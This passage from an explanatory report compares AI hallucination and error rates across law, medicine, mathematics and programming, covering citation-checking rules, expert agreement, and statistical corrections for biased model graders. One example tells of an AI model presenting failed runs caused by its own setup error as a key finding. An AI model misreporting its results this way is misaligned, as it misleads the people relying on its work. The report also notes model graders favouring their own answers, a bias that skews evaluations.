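Two experts who flipped coins would agree half the time, so 71% is less impressive than it may seem. Suppose that one of the two pieces of work really is better, that there are no ties, and that each expert picks the better one with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

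$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.82, so each expert is wrong 18% of the time. A model grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time would be right in about 75% of cases. It would therefore make about 7 more mistakes per 100 comparisons than an expert, even though the agreement rates of 66% and 71% differ by only 5 points.

These mistakes pull win rates toward 50%. If a model really does better work than the professional on 30% of tasks, experts who are wrong 18% of the time will give it a win rate of about 37%. If it does better work on 70% of tasks, they will give it about 63%. A real difference of 40 points between two domains would then look like one of 26. (The size of this effect depends on the assumption that experts make mistakes at random, and evaluators who measure their graders' mistakes can correct for them.)

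A study of medical summaries shows where experts disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper (2026) had 31 clinicians in Belgium mark the same 30 summaries of discharge letters, which hospitals write when a patient goes home. The letters came from real records that physicians had altered to protect the patients. For each summary, the clinicians answered 61 questions about layout and 33 about content, then rated the summary as a whole.

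The results include several figures that could serve as the error rate in a comparison with another domain, all from the same raters and the same summaries. Clinicians judged the content wrong or incomplete in 22.5% of their answers, mostly because something was missing. They reported a hallucination in 3.1% of answers and rated about 30% of the summaries bad or very bad overall.

On a typical content question, 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer. Two clinicians picked at random would agree about 72% of the time, close to the figure for GDPval. On medication, the median share who gave the more common answer was 69%, so two random clinicians would agree only about 56% of the time. At least half of the raters always agree on a yes-or-no question, so a "consensus" of 69% is much closer to the minimum of 50% than it sounds.

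The medication section also had the most hallucinations, at 7.8%, but clinicians disagreed about what counted as one. One letter listed vitamin D among the medicines at admission but not at discharge. GPT-4o described it as "unchanged", and only some of the clinicians called this a hallucination. Clinicians also disagreed about what the model's instructions meant by "temporary medication". Part of the high error rate for medication therefore comes from the wording of the task.

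Deschepper reports several measures of agreement that give very different impressions. Kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36. The intraclass correlation coefficient for all the questions together was 0.945, close to the maximum of 1, but almost two-thirds of the questions were about layout, and nearly everyone answered "yes" to most of those. The coefficient for the overall ratings of the summaries was 0.776.

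Kappa has the opposite weakness, because it falls when nearly all the marks are the same. Suppose two raters agree on 93% of answers. If each passes half of the answers, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.86. If each passes 95%, chance agreement is 90.5% and kappa is only 0.26. Experts in a domain where models rarely fail can therefore appear to disagree more than experts in a domain where models often fail. To compare agreement across domains, a reader needs kappa, the raw agreement and the share of answers that passed.

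### Errors that nobody listed in advance

The best argument for expert grading is that experts can notice errors that no answer key or rubric mentions. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and gave them too little room to write, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Probably no one would have written a criterion for this mistake in advance, but someone who knows how such experiments work can see that the conclusion is worthless.

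Experts can also judge whether a mistake matters. In the tenant example, the rubric takes off 4 points for an invented law whether it is in a footnote or is the basis of the whole answer, but a lawyer would treat the two cases differently. This advantage is greatest for long, open tasks and smaller for the kind that many benchmarks use. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in GDPval and two similar benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A careful rubric can probably cover most of what might go wrong in such tasks.

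### Standards that differ between graders and professions

The main argument against expert grading is that standards vary between graders and can drift as a grader tires or gets used to a model's style. One of Deschepper's clinicians agreed with the others much less than the rest did, perhaps because that clinician started and finished late. Averaging the marks of 31 people reduces the effect of such differences. Few evaluators can afford that many, and an error rate based on one or two experts may reflect their standards as much as the model's performance.

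Averaging over more experts does not make error rates comparable if one profession grades more strictly than another. Lawyers may reject a memo because of one weak citation, while physicians may accept a summary with a small omission because they expect to read the original letter. Adding more lawyers would only give a more precise estimate of how often lawyers reject memos.

A human baseline like METR's would solve part of this problem. Suppose experts accept 60% of a model's answers in both medicine and law, but accept 90% of their colleagues' work in medicine and only 68% in law. The model's raw error rate is 40% in both domains. But its acceptance rate is 67% of the human rate in medicine and 88% in law, so it comes much closer to matching professionals in law. This adjustment assumes that the human work was equally good in both fields, and evaluators would need other evidence for that.

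## Check what legal evaluations require of citations

Besides checking whether an answer is true, legal graders often check whether the cited source supports it, a test that graders in other domains leave out. Suppose a model is asked whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. It correctly says yes, but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right. Magesh et al. use this example of a misgrounded answer and count it as a hallucination. A model could make the same kind of mistake on a multiple-choice medical exam without losing a mark, because it doesn't have to cite a source.

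### Four levels of citation checking

Evaluators can check a citation more or less strictly:

1. The source exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed cases and quotations that ChatGPT had invented, and the court sanctioned them.
2. The citation is accurate. The name, court, year and page are right, and any passage it refers to is really there. Westlaw's AI tool referred to a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that the rules do not contain.
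3. The source supports the claim. The same tool said that the Supreme Court, in *Robers v. United States*, had treated collateral received by a lender as a return of part of a fraudulent loan. The court held the opposite.
4. The source is still good law and applies to the question. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision, *Arturo D.*, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overruled it.

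A program with a database of cases can do the first check and much of the second. The third requires someone to read the source, and the fourth also requires them to know what later courts and legislatures have done.

Stricter checks can only raise the error rate. Suppose that out of 100 citations, 2 refer to cases that do not exist, 5 more have wrong details, 15 more do not support the claim, and 8 more are outdated or come from the wrong jurisdiction. The error rate is 2%, 7%, 22% or 30%, depending on where the evaluator stops checking. These numbers are invented, but the HalluHard benchmark did find that far more citations fail on support than on existence. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cite cases for claims the cases do not support.

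The fourth level covers several problems, and Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, list ones involving an answer's jurisdiction, its date, the stage of the proceedings, and whether the source is binding. In their main example, a user has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. A model says yes and cites a real, current rule, but another part of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. The same citation would have been correct if the user had lost to a private company, so a grader has to compare the source with the facts of the case.

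Taranukhin and Shwartz tested their scheme on 18 answers they wrote themselves, so their work shows how a grader could mark such failures separately, but not how often real models produce them.

### How Magesh's team tested the legal tools

The 17–33% range for legal research tools comes from a study that checked citations at all four levels. To avoid choosing questions that made the tools fail, Magesh's team registered 202 questions publicly in March 2024, before running the evaluation. The questions fall into four groups:

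- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers;
- 70 questions about law that differs between courts or has recently changed;
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian was charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels;
- 30 questions of factual recall, such as who wrote a particular opinion.

The team put these questions to three legal tools that search databases and to GPT-4 without a database. Legal experts then graded every answer by hand in two steps.

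They first judged correctness. One false statement made an answer incorrect, while a true but partial answer counted as correct. An irrelevant answer counted as a refusal.

They then judged the citations in correct answers only. An answer was grounded if applicable sources supported all its important legal claims, ungrounded if one of those claims had no source, and misgrounded if a cited source did not support the claim. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinations. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete, and only correct, grounded answers counted as accurate.

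These are the hallucination rates for each group, calculated from the published counts:

| Questions | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 20% | 34% | 14% | 43% |
| Differing or changing law | 19% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| False premise | 18% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| Factual recall | 3% | 17% | 13% | 57% |
| All | 17% | 33% | 17% | 43% |

Accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, although one might expect traps to produce the most errors. Westlaw answered 73% of them accurately, compared with 38% of the other questions. The marking rule explains some of this, because on these questions alone an answer counted as correct if it said that the tool had found no relevant sources. (Ask Practical Law AI was an exception, because it gave incomplete answers to 20 of the 22.)

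Magesh's team found that a model's tendency to agree with a mistaken user contributed to only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's, although LLRX calls this tendency one of the most dangerous causes of hallucination. Lexis+ AI's most common problem was retrieving the wrong documents, while Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents and then misread them.

To test the marking rules, a fourth expert re-marked 48 of the answers using only the written instructions. This expert gave the same final label as the original markers for 85.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for open legal answers, although with only 48 answers the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 73% to 93%.

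### The same answers under other rules

The published counts allow a reader to recalculate the rates under different rules. The last two columns below leave out incomplete answers. The last one also allows for length, using the earlier conversion from answers to sentences and again assuming 20 words per sentence:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Rate, all questions | Rate, direct answers | Estimated rate per sentence |
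|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 | 37 | 34 | 17% | 21% | 2% |
| Westlaw | 85 | 51 | 66 | 33% | 44% | 3% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 | 128 | 34 | 17% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 17 | 87 | 43% | 47% | – |

Ask Practical Law AI gave many incomplete answers, so it again looks much worse when only direct answers are counted. It looks even worse after adjusting for length, because its answers averaged 175 words, half the length of Westlaw's.

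Leaving out incomplete answers also shrinks Westlaw's advantage over GPT-4 from 10 points to 3. But the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which probably made it decline less often and hallucinate more.

Another possible rule is to count only invented cases. The markers had a code for sources that do not exist, but the published totals combine these with other hallucinations. The markers also did not judge the citations in incorrect answers, so even a count of that code would miss some invented cases.

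The paper includes 20 examples of hallucinations by the legal tools. None involves an invented case, though one involves the non-existent paragraph of the bankruptcy rules. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, not at random. Still, the examples suggest that the legal tools' rates would be far below 17% and 33% if only invented cases counted. The rates might not be zero, because Magesh mentions a 2024 report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases supposedly decided in 2025.

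A tool can also do well on citation checks by leaving citations out. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh's team suspects the tool hides citations to cases Westlaw has flagged as bad law but keeps the claims taken from them. An evaluator who checked only the citations would then miss some of the claims most likely to be false.

### The vendors' objections

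LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had advertised their tools as avoiding hallucinations. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" and later explained that it was promising reliable links, not perfect answers. A Thomson Reuters executive appeared to use "hallucination" only for invented cases, statutes and regulations. By these definitions, most of the errors in the study may not count as hallucinations.

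Magesh replies that a tool could then link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, whatever the question, and still count as free of hallucinations. This is a good reason not to rely on the narrow definition when choosing a tool, but a count of invented cases can still be useful if the vendor says clearly that it counts nothing else. Thomson Reuters did not say this consistently. In a press release, another of its executives defined hallucinations as plausible but completely false responses, which would include many false statements about real cases.

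Thomson Reuters refused three requests to test Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and gave the researchers access only after they had published their first results. Those results covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches Thomson Reuters's own articles about legal practice instead of cases and statutes. It is poorly suited to many of the questions, but Magesh points out that Thomson Reuters marketed it for general legal research. The test was therefore a fair check of that marketing.

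LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool after the test, and Magesh accepts that the results do not apply to the new version. The researchers had noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during the study.

Critics could also object that the questions were harder than those lawyers usually ask. Magesh agrees that the rates do not estimate how often lawyers see hallucinations in ordinary use, and that only the vendors know what their users ask. The aim was to test the claim that searching a database had solved the problem of hallucination. The results by group partly answer the objection. On the 150 questions in the first two groups, which are closest to ordinary legal research, Lexis+ AI hallucinated 19% of the time and Westlaw 37%. Both rates are slightly higher than the published overall rates, so the false-premise and recall questions lowered the overall rates.

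### What other legal tests count

In an earlier study, *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked general-purpose models more than 800,000 questions with verifiable answers. LLRX reports hallucination rates of 58% for GPT-4, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2. Dahl and colleagues checked the answers against an outside database but did not check whether cited sources supported them.

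Their rule was therefore easier to pass than Magesh's, yet GPT-4 had a higher error rate under it, 58% compared with 43%. Magesh used a later version of GPT-4, but the choice of questions probably matters too. The 30 recall questions were meant to test weaknesses that Dahl and colleagues had found, and GPT-4's error rate on those was 57%.

Magesh's comparison used the same questions and marking rule for every system, and found that legal tools lowered the rate by 10 to 26 points. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) places Magesh's 17–33% rate for legal tools next to a rate of at least 58% for general-purpose models, from which a reader could conclude that the reduction is 25 to 41 points.

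All of these products are now out of date. A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, used 200 questions from law firms and collected answers in July 2025 from three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers working without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing their source. Accuracy made up 50% of the total score, citation quality 40%, and presentation 10%.

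The AI products earned 78% to 81% of the points for accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). For citations, the legal tools averaged 76% and ChatGPT 70%.

LLRX's conclusion that about one in five answers contains errors doesn't follow from the accuracy scores, because they include partial credit. Evaluators gave each answer up to 3 points for accuracy, and an answer with the right conclusion but minor errors or omissions earned 2. A tool could average 80%, or 2.4 points, with full marks on 80% of answers and zero on the rest, or with full marks on 40% and 2 points on the other 60%. So the share of answers that lost points could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

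Vals AI is also more lenient about citations. A correct, clearly written answer that cites a law the legislature has since replaced can still earn 2 of the 3 citation points, for a total score of 87%. An equally correct and clear answer scores 60% even if none of its citations supports it. Magesh's markers would call both answers hallucinations, while Dahl and colleagues would count both as correct.

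The evaluators may also have missed some bad citations. Vals AI gave them model answers with the expected sources so they would not have to do the research themselves, and removed links to the vendors' private databases to hide which tool wrote each answer. LawNext reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and that another large vendor, vLex, withdrew before publication. The results therefore can't show whether the tools in Magesh's study have improved.

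Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer products from both companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the US states. Westlaw's survey tool got 42% wrong and Lexis+ AI got 36% wrong. These rates are higher than those from 2024, but they don't show that the products have become worse, because comparing the laws of many states is a harder task and the new study counted wrong yes-or-no answers instead of unsupported citations.

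The two tools tended to make opposite mistakes. Westlaw found 91% of the state laws in the answer key but also reported 596 that were not in it, while Lexis+ AI found only 29%. The answer key, which government attorneys had compiled, was missing some laws. Correcting it raised the measured accuracy of STARA, a research tool that some of the authors had helped to develop, from 83% to 92%. Afane and colleagues did not regrade the commercial tools against the corrected key, so some of Westlaw's 596 apparent errors may be real laws that the attorneys missed.

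The highest error rates come from *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 legal agents on tasks in Chinese law. These agents are models that plan their work and use search tools. A model grader looked for 27 kinds of error in each agent's reasoning, searches and final answer. Only four concern legal sources, such as inventing one or citing the wrong paragraph. The others include misreading a search result or missing a deadline.

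The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a general method for using tools, made at least one error in 89% of its runs. This does not mean that 89% of its final answers were wrong, because a run could contain an error and still end with the right answer. On closed questions, which have a definite answer, the systems made a legal error in their reasoning in an average of 68% of the runs that ended with the right answer. The test was also unusually hard, because Zhou and colleagues kept a closed question only if six other models had each failed it four times.

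Gemini 3.1 Pro does well on another legal test. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked it fourth in October 2026, and the top three models each got about 12% of the questions wrong. Most LegalBench tasks supply the text to analyse, so a model does not have to find or cite sources.

| Test | What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues | Wrong answers, without checking support | 58% to 88% |
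| Magesh | Answers with a false statement or an unsupportive source | 17% to 33% for legal tools, 43% for GPT-4 |
| Vals AI, legal research | Accuracy points lost | 19% to 22% |
| Afane and colleagues | Wrong yes-or-no answers | 36% and 42% for the commercial tools |
| Zhou and colleagues | Runs with any of 27 kinds of error | 89% to 99% |
| Vals AI, LegalBench | Wrong answers to reasoning tasks | About 12% for the top three models |

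A reader could therefore find an error rate of either 12% or 89% for law in 2026 and use it to make law look better or worse than almost any other domain.

### The same citation rule in medicine and programming

None of the medical and programming studies described so far used Magesh's rule, but an invented example shows how it might affect a medical error rate. Suppose a model gives 100 medical answers, 10 of which contain a false statement. If the model cites no sources, the rule gives a hallucination rate of 10% and classes the other 90 answers as incomplete. If the evaluator then asks for sources and the model gives an unsuitable one for 18 of the 90 correct answers, the rate rises to 28%, although the medical advice is the same.

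To compare error rates in law and medicine, an evaluator has to ask for citations in both domains and grade them by the same rule, because otherwise the legal model has an extra way to fail.

The study of clinical notes checked for support only against the transcript. Under the legal rule, a note that repeated a doctor's mistake would count as a hallucination. The 1.47% rate would probably rise, though nobody can tell by how much without regrading the notes.

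Each level has a rough equivalent in programming. A package has to exist, the code has to use the right names for its functions, those functions have to do what the program needs, and the installed version has to support them. Running the code against good tests checks most of this at once. But unit tests don't check the explanation that comes with the code, so a model that wrote a working program but cited the wrong page of the documentation would pass the tests and fail the legal rule.

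The published rates for invented packages cover only the first level. The closest legal equivalent is the rate of invented cases, so a reader should not compare the 5.2% invented-package rate for commercial models with the 17–33% for legal tools. Even an invented-case rate would be comparable to the package rate only if it were measured per citation rather than per answer.

### Whether lawyers need the stricter rule

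Lawyers have good reasons to want the stricter rule. Judges decide cases based on statutes and earlier decisions, so a true statement of the law is of little use in court without a source that supports it. Misgrounded answers can also be harder to detect than invented cases, because a quick search can show that a case does not exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find out that it does not support the answer.

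*Commit or Abstain?* cites a tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In October 2026, a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The tracker's counts cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI or how many errors the courts missed.

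The rule's main drawback is that it treats very different mistakes alike. Magesh acknowledges that an overruled case, which the study counts as misgrounded, can still help a lawyer begin a search. A lawyer who reads every source may lose only a few minutes to such a citation, but someone without a lawyer might rely on the case in court.

A human baseline would help here too, as it did for code. LLRX describes a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues with 127 law students. Students using a legal AI tool with a database produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI. Practising lawyers might do better or worse than the students.

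The strict rule suits a lawyer deciding whether to trust a tool, but it makes legal error rates hard to compare with those from other domains. An evaluator can meet both needs by reporting incorrect answers and misgrounded answers separately. Magesh's team released its labels for half of the questions, so readers can count the incorrect answers alone in that half. That count is the better one to compare with a medical error rate, as long as the medical evaluators also failed an answer for any false statement.

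## Estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct for it

Even when evaluators agree on what counts as an error, they can still publish misleading error rates, because every grader misses some errors and flags some correct answers. How often a grader makes each mistake can differ between domains. An evaluator who estimates both frequencies can correct for them.

### How a grader's mistakes change the measured rate

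Let $e$ be the true error rate. The grader's sensitivity $s$ is the share of real errors it flags, and its specificity $c$ is the share of sound answers it passes. The flagged answers consist of real errors, $e \cdot s$, and false alarms, $(1-e)(1-c)$, so the measured rate $q$ is

$$q = e \cdot s + (1-e)(1-c)$$

Suppose 10% of a model's answers in both mathematics and law contain a false statement or an invalid step. The mathematics evaluator checks only the final answer. This catches half of the bad answers and never fails a sound one, so $s$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 1. The legal evaluator fails any answer with a doubtful citation, which catches 95% of the bad answers but also fails 10% of the sound ones.

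| Per 1,000 answers | Mathematics, final-answer check | Law, strict citation check |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 100 | 100 |
| Real errors flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Sound answers flagged | 0 | 90 |
| Measured error rate | 5% | 18.5% |

Law looks almost four times as error-prone as mathematics, but almost half of the flagged legal answers are correct. False alarms keep a measured rate high however good the model is, as wrong answer keys do. If the true error rate fell to 1% in both domains, the measured rate would be 0.5% in mathematics and about 11% in law.

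The same grader can overstate one model's error rate and understate another's. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the point where the bias changes direction. Expressed as a true error rate, that point is $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$. The grader overstates rates below it and understates rates above it. For the citation check, the point is 67%.

### Working back to the true rate

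Solving the equation for $e$ gives

$$e = \frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

In mathematics this is 0.05/0.5, and in law it is 0.085/0.85. Both equal 10%.

The formula comes from medicine. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a correction. Here the grader corresponds to the test and a bad answer to the disease.

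The denominator, $s+c-1$, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags sound and bad answers equally often, in which case no correction can recover the true rate. If a grader has the same $s$ and $c$ in two domains, the measured difference in error rates is J times the true difference, so a J of 0.5 halves the difference.

Sensitivity and specificity swap depending on whether a paper corrects the failure rate or the share of correct answers, so readers who look up these values should check which one it uses. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses the failure rate, as above, while Lee and colleagues use the share of correct answers.

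### Estimating sensitivity and specificity

An evaluator can apply the correction in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of answers in each domain, including answers that the grader passed.
2. Have the best available markers judge the sample without seeing the grader's marks.
3. Calculate $s$ and $c$ separately for each domain.
4. Put them into the formula with the grader's rate on the full set of answers.
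5. Calculate an interval that allows for chance in both the full set and the sample.

In the legal example, suppose experts mark 200 answers and find 20 bad ones. The grader flagged 19 of those 20, so $s$ is 0.95. It passed 162 of the 180 sound answers, so $c$ is 0.90.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate. With $n$ answers in the full set, and $m_1$ bad and $m_0$ sound answers in a separate hand-marked sample, it is

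$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{e^2s(1-s)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-e)^2c(1-c)}{m_0}\right]$$

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this on either side of the estimate. If the grader marks 2,000 answers in each domain, the intervals around the corrected rate of 10% are roughly:

| Answers marked by hand in each domain | Mathematics | Law | Law minus mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
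| 50 | 1% to 19% | 0% to 20% | −13 to +13 points |
| 200 | 5% to 15% | 5% to 15% | −7 to +7 points |
| 800 | 7% to 13% | 7% to 13% | −4 to +4 points |

The correction removes the false difference of 13.5 points. But with 200 hand-marked answers in each domain, a real difference of up to 7 points in either direction is still plausible. The intervals for 50 answers are especially rough, because that sample contains only about five bad answers. Lee and colleagues adjust for small samples by adding a few imaginary right and wrong marks before calculating the interval.

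A small validation sample can leave the corrected rate uncertain. Edwards and colleagues corrected the results of a rapid HIV test in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive. A separate study of 221 infected and 32 uninfected people had found that the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 96.9%. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study.

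The formula can give an impossible error rate. If the legal grader flagged only 8% of a new set of answers, the corrected error rate would be −2.4%. This could happen by chance, or because the values of $s$ and $c$ don't apply to those answers.

### Combining hand marks with a model grader's marks

An evaluator who has 200 expert marks could report the error rate from those marks alone. In the legal example, this gives a narrower interval than the correction does. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of seven model graders was accurate enough for the corrected rate to improve on the human marks alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

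Prediction-powered inference uses the same marks more efficiently. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the grader's rate on the large set and subtract the amount by which the grader overstated the rate in the hand-marked sample:

$$\hat e = q - (q_h - e_h)$$

Here $q_h$ is the grader's rate in the sample and $e_h$ is the experts' rate. The legal grader flagged 37 of the 200 answers, or 18.5%, and the experts found errors in 10%, so the estimate is 18.5% − 8.5% = 10%. If the sample is random, this estimate is right on average, however biased the grader is.

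A later version adds a weight, $\lambda$, for how far to rely on the grader:

$$\hat e = e_h + \lambda(q-q_h)$$

A weight of 0 ignores the grader and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen one makes it at least as precise as the hand marks alone. For the legal example the best weight is about 0.46:

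| Method, with 200 hand-marked and 2,000 model-marked legal answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Hand marks alone | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Correction formula | 4.8% to 15.2% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6% to 14.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 6.8% to 13.2% |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the correction formula in large samples. It is the better choice when the evaluator can mark a random sample of the answers being evaluated.

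The correction formula works better than subtraction when the hand marks come from an earlier test. Suppose the evaluator reuses them for a new model whose true error rate is 2%, and the grader flags 11.7% of its answers. The formula gives 2%, but subtracting the old 8.5 points gives 3.2%, because the overstatement depends on how many answers are bad. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason. The formula still assumes that the grader has the same $s$ and $c$ on the new model's answers, and this assumption often fails in practice.

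### One grader in four subjects

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these methods on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, where the stored answers supply the true error rates. The graders read a model's reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the right option. These are the results for Mistral Large grading Gemma 3 12B, restated as error rates. The last two columns use hand marks for that model and subject, with 95% intervals in brackets:

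| Subject | True rate | Grader's rate | $s$ | $c$ | Correction formula | Weighted prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.89 | 28% (17–41%) | 26% (22–30%) |
| Biology | 23% | 30% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 43% (0–100%) | 19% (15–25%) |
| Engineering | 61% | 52% | 0.64 | 0.71 | 67% (49–87%) | 58% (52–63%) |
| Law | 67% | 28% | 0.28 | 0.86 | 98% (62–100%) | 63% (58–68%) |

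Grading hid most of the true 40-point difference between law and mathematics, leaving the grader's rates only 5 points apart. The grader even rated the model slightly worse at biology than at law. The main reason is that it passed 72% of the wrong legal answers.

The table also shows why $s$ and $c$ must come from the same domain as the answers. Correcting the grader's legal rate with its values for mathematics gives 41%, far below the true 67%. Even with the legal values, J is only 0.14, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies sampling errors. Prediction-powered inference avoids this by relying mostly on the hand marks when the grader is poor.

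A grader can also be more accurate on one model's answers than on another's in the same subject. In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of the correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 75% of those from Gemma. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the values for Qwen, Gemma appeared 33 points less accurate, and the interval excluded zero. Fiedler therefore recommends that evaluators report $s$, $c$ and J for each model, with intervals, and state whether they reused hand marks from another model.

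The grader had to judge the reasoning, but the stored key records only whether the final letter was right. Some of the grader's apparent mistakes may therefore be lucky guesses that it correctly rejected, which would make the measured specificity too low. This would not explain why the grader passed so many wrong legal answers.

### Model graders on German clinical questions

*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) compared model graders with physicians on 3,800 German medical questions. Each question was a sentence with one gap, taken from flashcards that medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Five models filled the gaps, giving 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine model graders then marked answers as correct or incorrect. Both groups could see a reference answer and could abstain. All ten physicians marked the answers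 to 200 of the questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each remaining question, and another marked any answer that the first two did not settle.

The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' consensus on 87.8% of answers. On average, a physician agreed with the consensus of the other nine on 88.3%. Kappa was 0.694 for Gemini and 0.709 for the physicians, but Gemini's interval ran from 0.619 to 0.754, so it could be noticeably less reliable than a physician. The weakest grader, Gemma 3 4B, agreed with the consensus on 69.2% of answers.

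Agreement alone doesn't show how far a grader's mistakes shift an error rate. The physicians judged 34% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers to be wrong. A grader that mismarked 12% of all the model's answers would report an error rate of 22% if all its mistakes were missed errors and 46% if they were all false alarms. Philipp and colleagues do not report sensitivity or specificity, so readers cannot apply the correction to their graders.

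They do report that four of the five graders that had also answered the questions marked their own answers more generously than graders from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, was 4 points harsher on itself. Graders also favoured other models from their own family in five of six comparisons, by 4 to 12 points. These figures compare model graders with each other, so they do not show how far any of them departed from the physicians. But a bias of this size could easily change which of two similar models looks better. It could also distort a comparison of domains if a model grades itself in medicine and an unrelated model grades it in law.

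The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two graders closest to the physicians, never abstained, so an evaluator cannot count on such graders to identify the answers that need a physician. This does not prove that the models were overconfident, because the instructions told graders to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer.

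The study used small or inexpensive models as graders, mostly with reasoning off or set low. The answers they graded were only a word or a short phrase. Stronger graders may do better, but longer answers would probably be harder to grade.

### When there is no trusted standard

The correction is only as accurate as the hand marks. Suppose 10% of answers are bad in both law and mathematics, but the experts who mark the legal sample notice only 60% of the bad ones. The corrected rate for law will be about 6%. If the mathematics markers find every error, their corrected rate will be 10%, and law will wrongly look safer. The errors that experts miss are also the kind that weak oversight would leave in a model, so the correction is least reliable in the domains that matter most to the argument about weak oversight.

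*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* addresses a similar problem in epidemiology, where some diseases have no reliable test. One approach is to combine several imperfect tests, but the simplest versions assume that the tests err independently. That assumption probably fails for model graders that favour models from their own family, and lawyers with the same training may overlook the same errors.

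A reader without hand-graded answers can still try a range of plausible values for the grader's sensitivity and specificity, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. If the legal grader's sensitivity is between 0.8 and 1 and its specificity is between 0.85 and 0.95, a measured rate of 18.5% could mean a true rate from 4% to 18%.

The correction also cannot remove a difference in what each field counts as an error. The final-answer check had a sensitivity of 0.5 only because an invalid step counted as an error. If the mathematicians decided that only the final number mattered, the check would catch every error and the true rate would be 5%. If the lawyers decided that an unsuitable source was an error, the 90 false alarms per 1,000 answers could all count as real errors, making the true rate 19%. Each rate would be accurate by its field's standard, but law would still look almost four times as error-prone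 as mathematics.

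## Measure both domains under one protocol

Error rates from two domains can each be accurate by their own domain's grading standards and still not show which domain is harder for models. To find out, an evaluator can grade the answers from each domain under both domains' rules, which statisticians call a crossed design.

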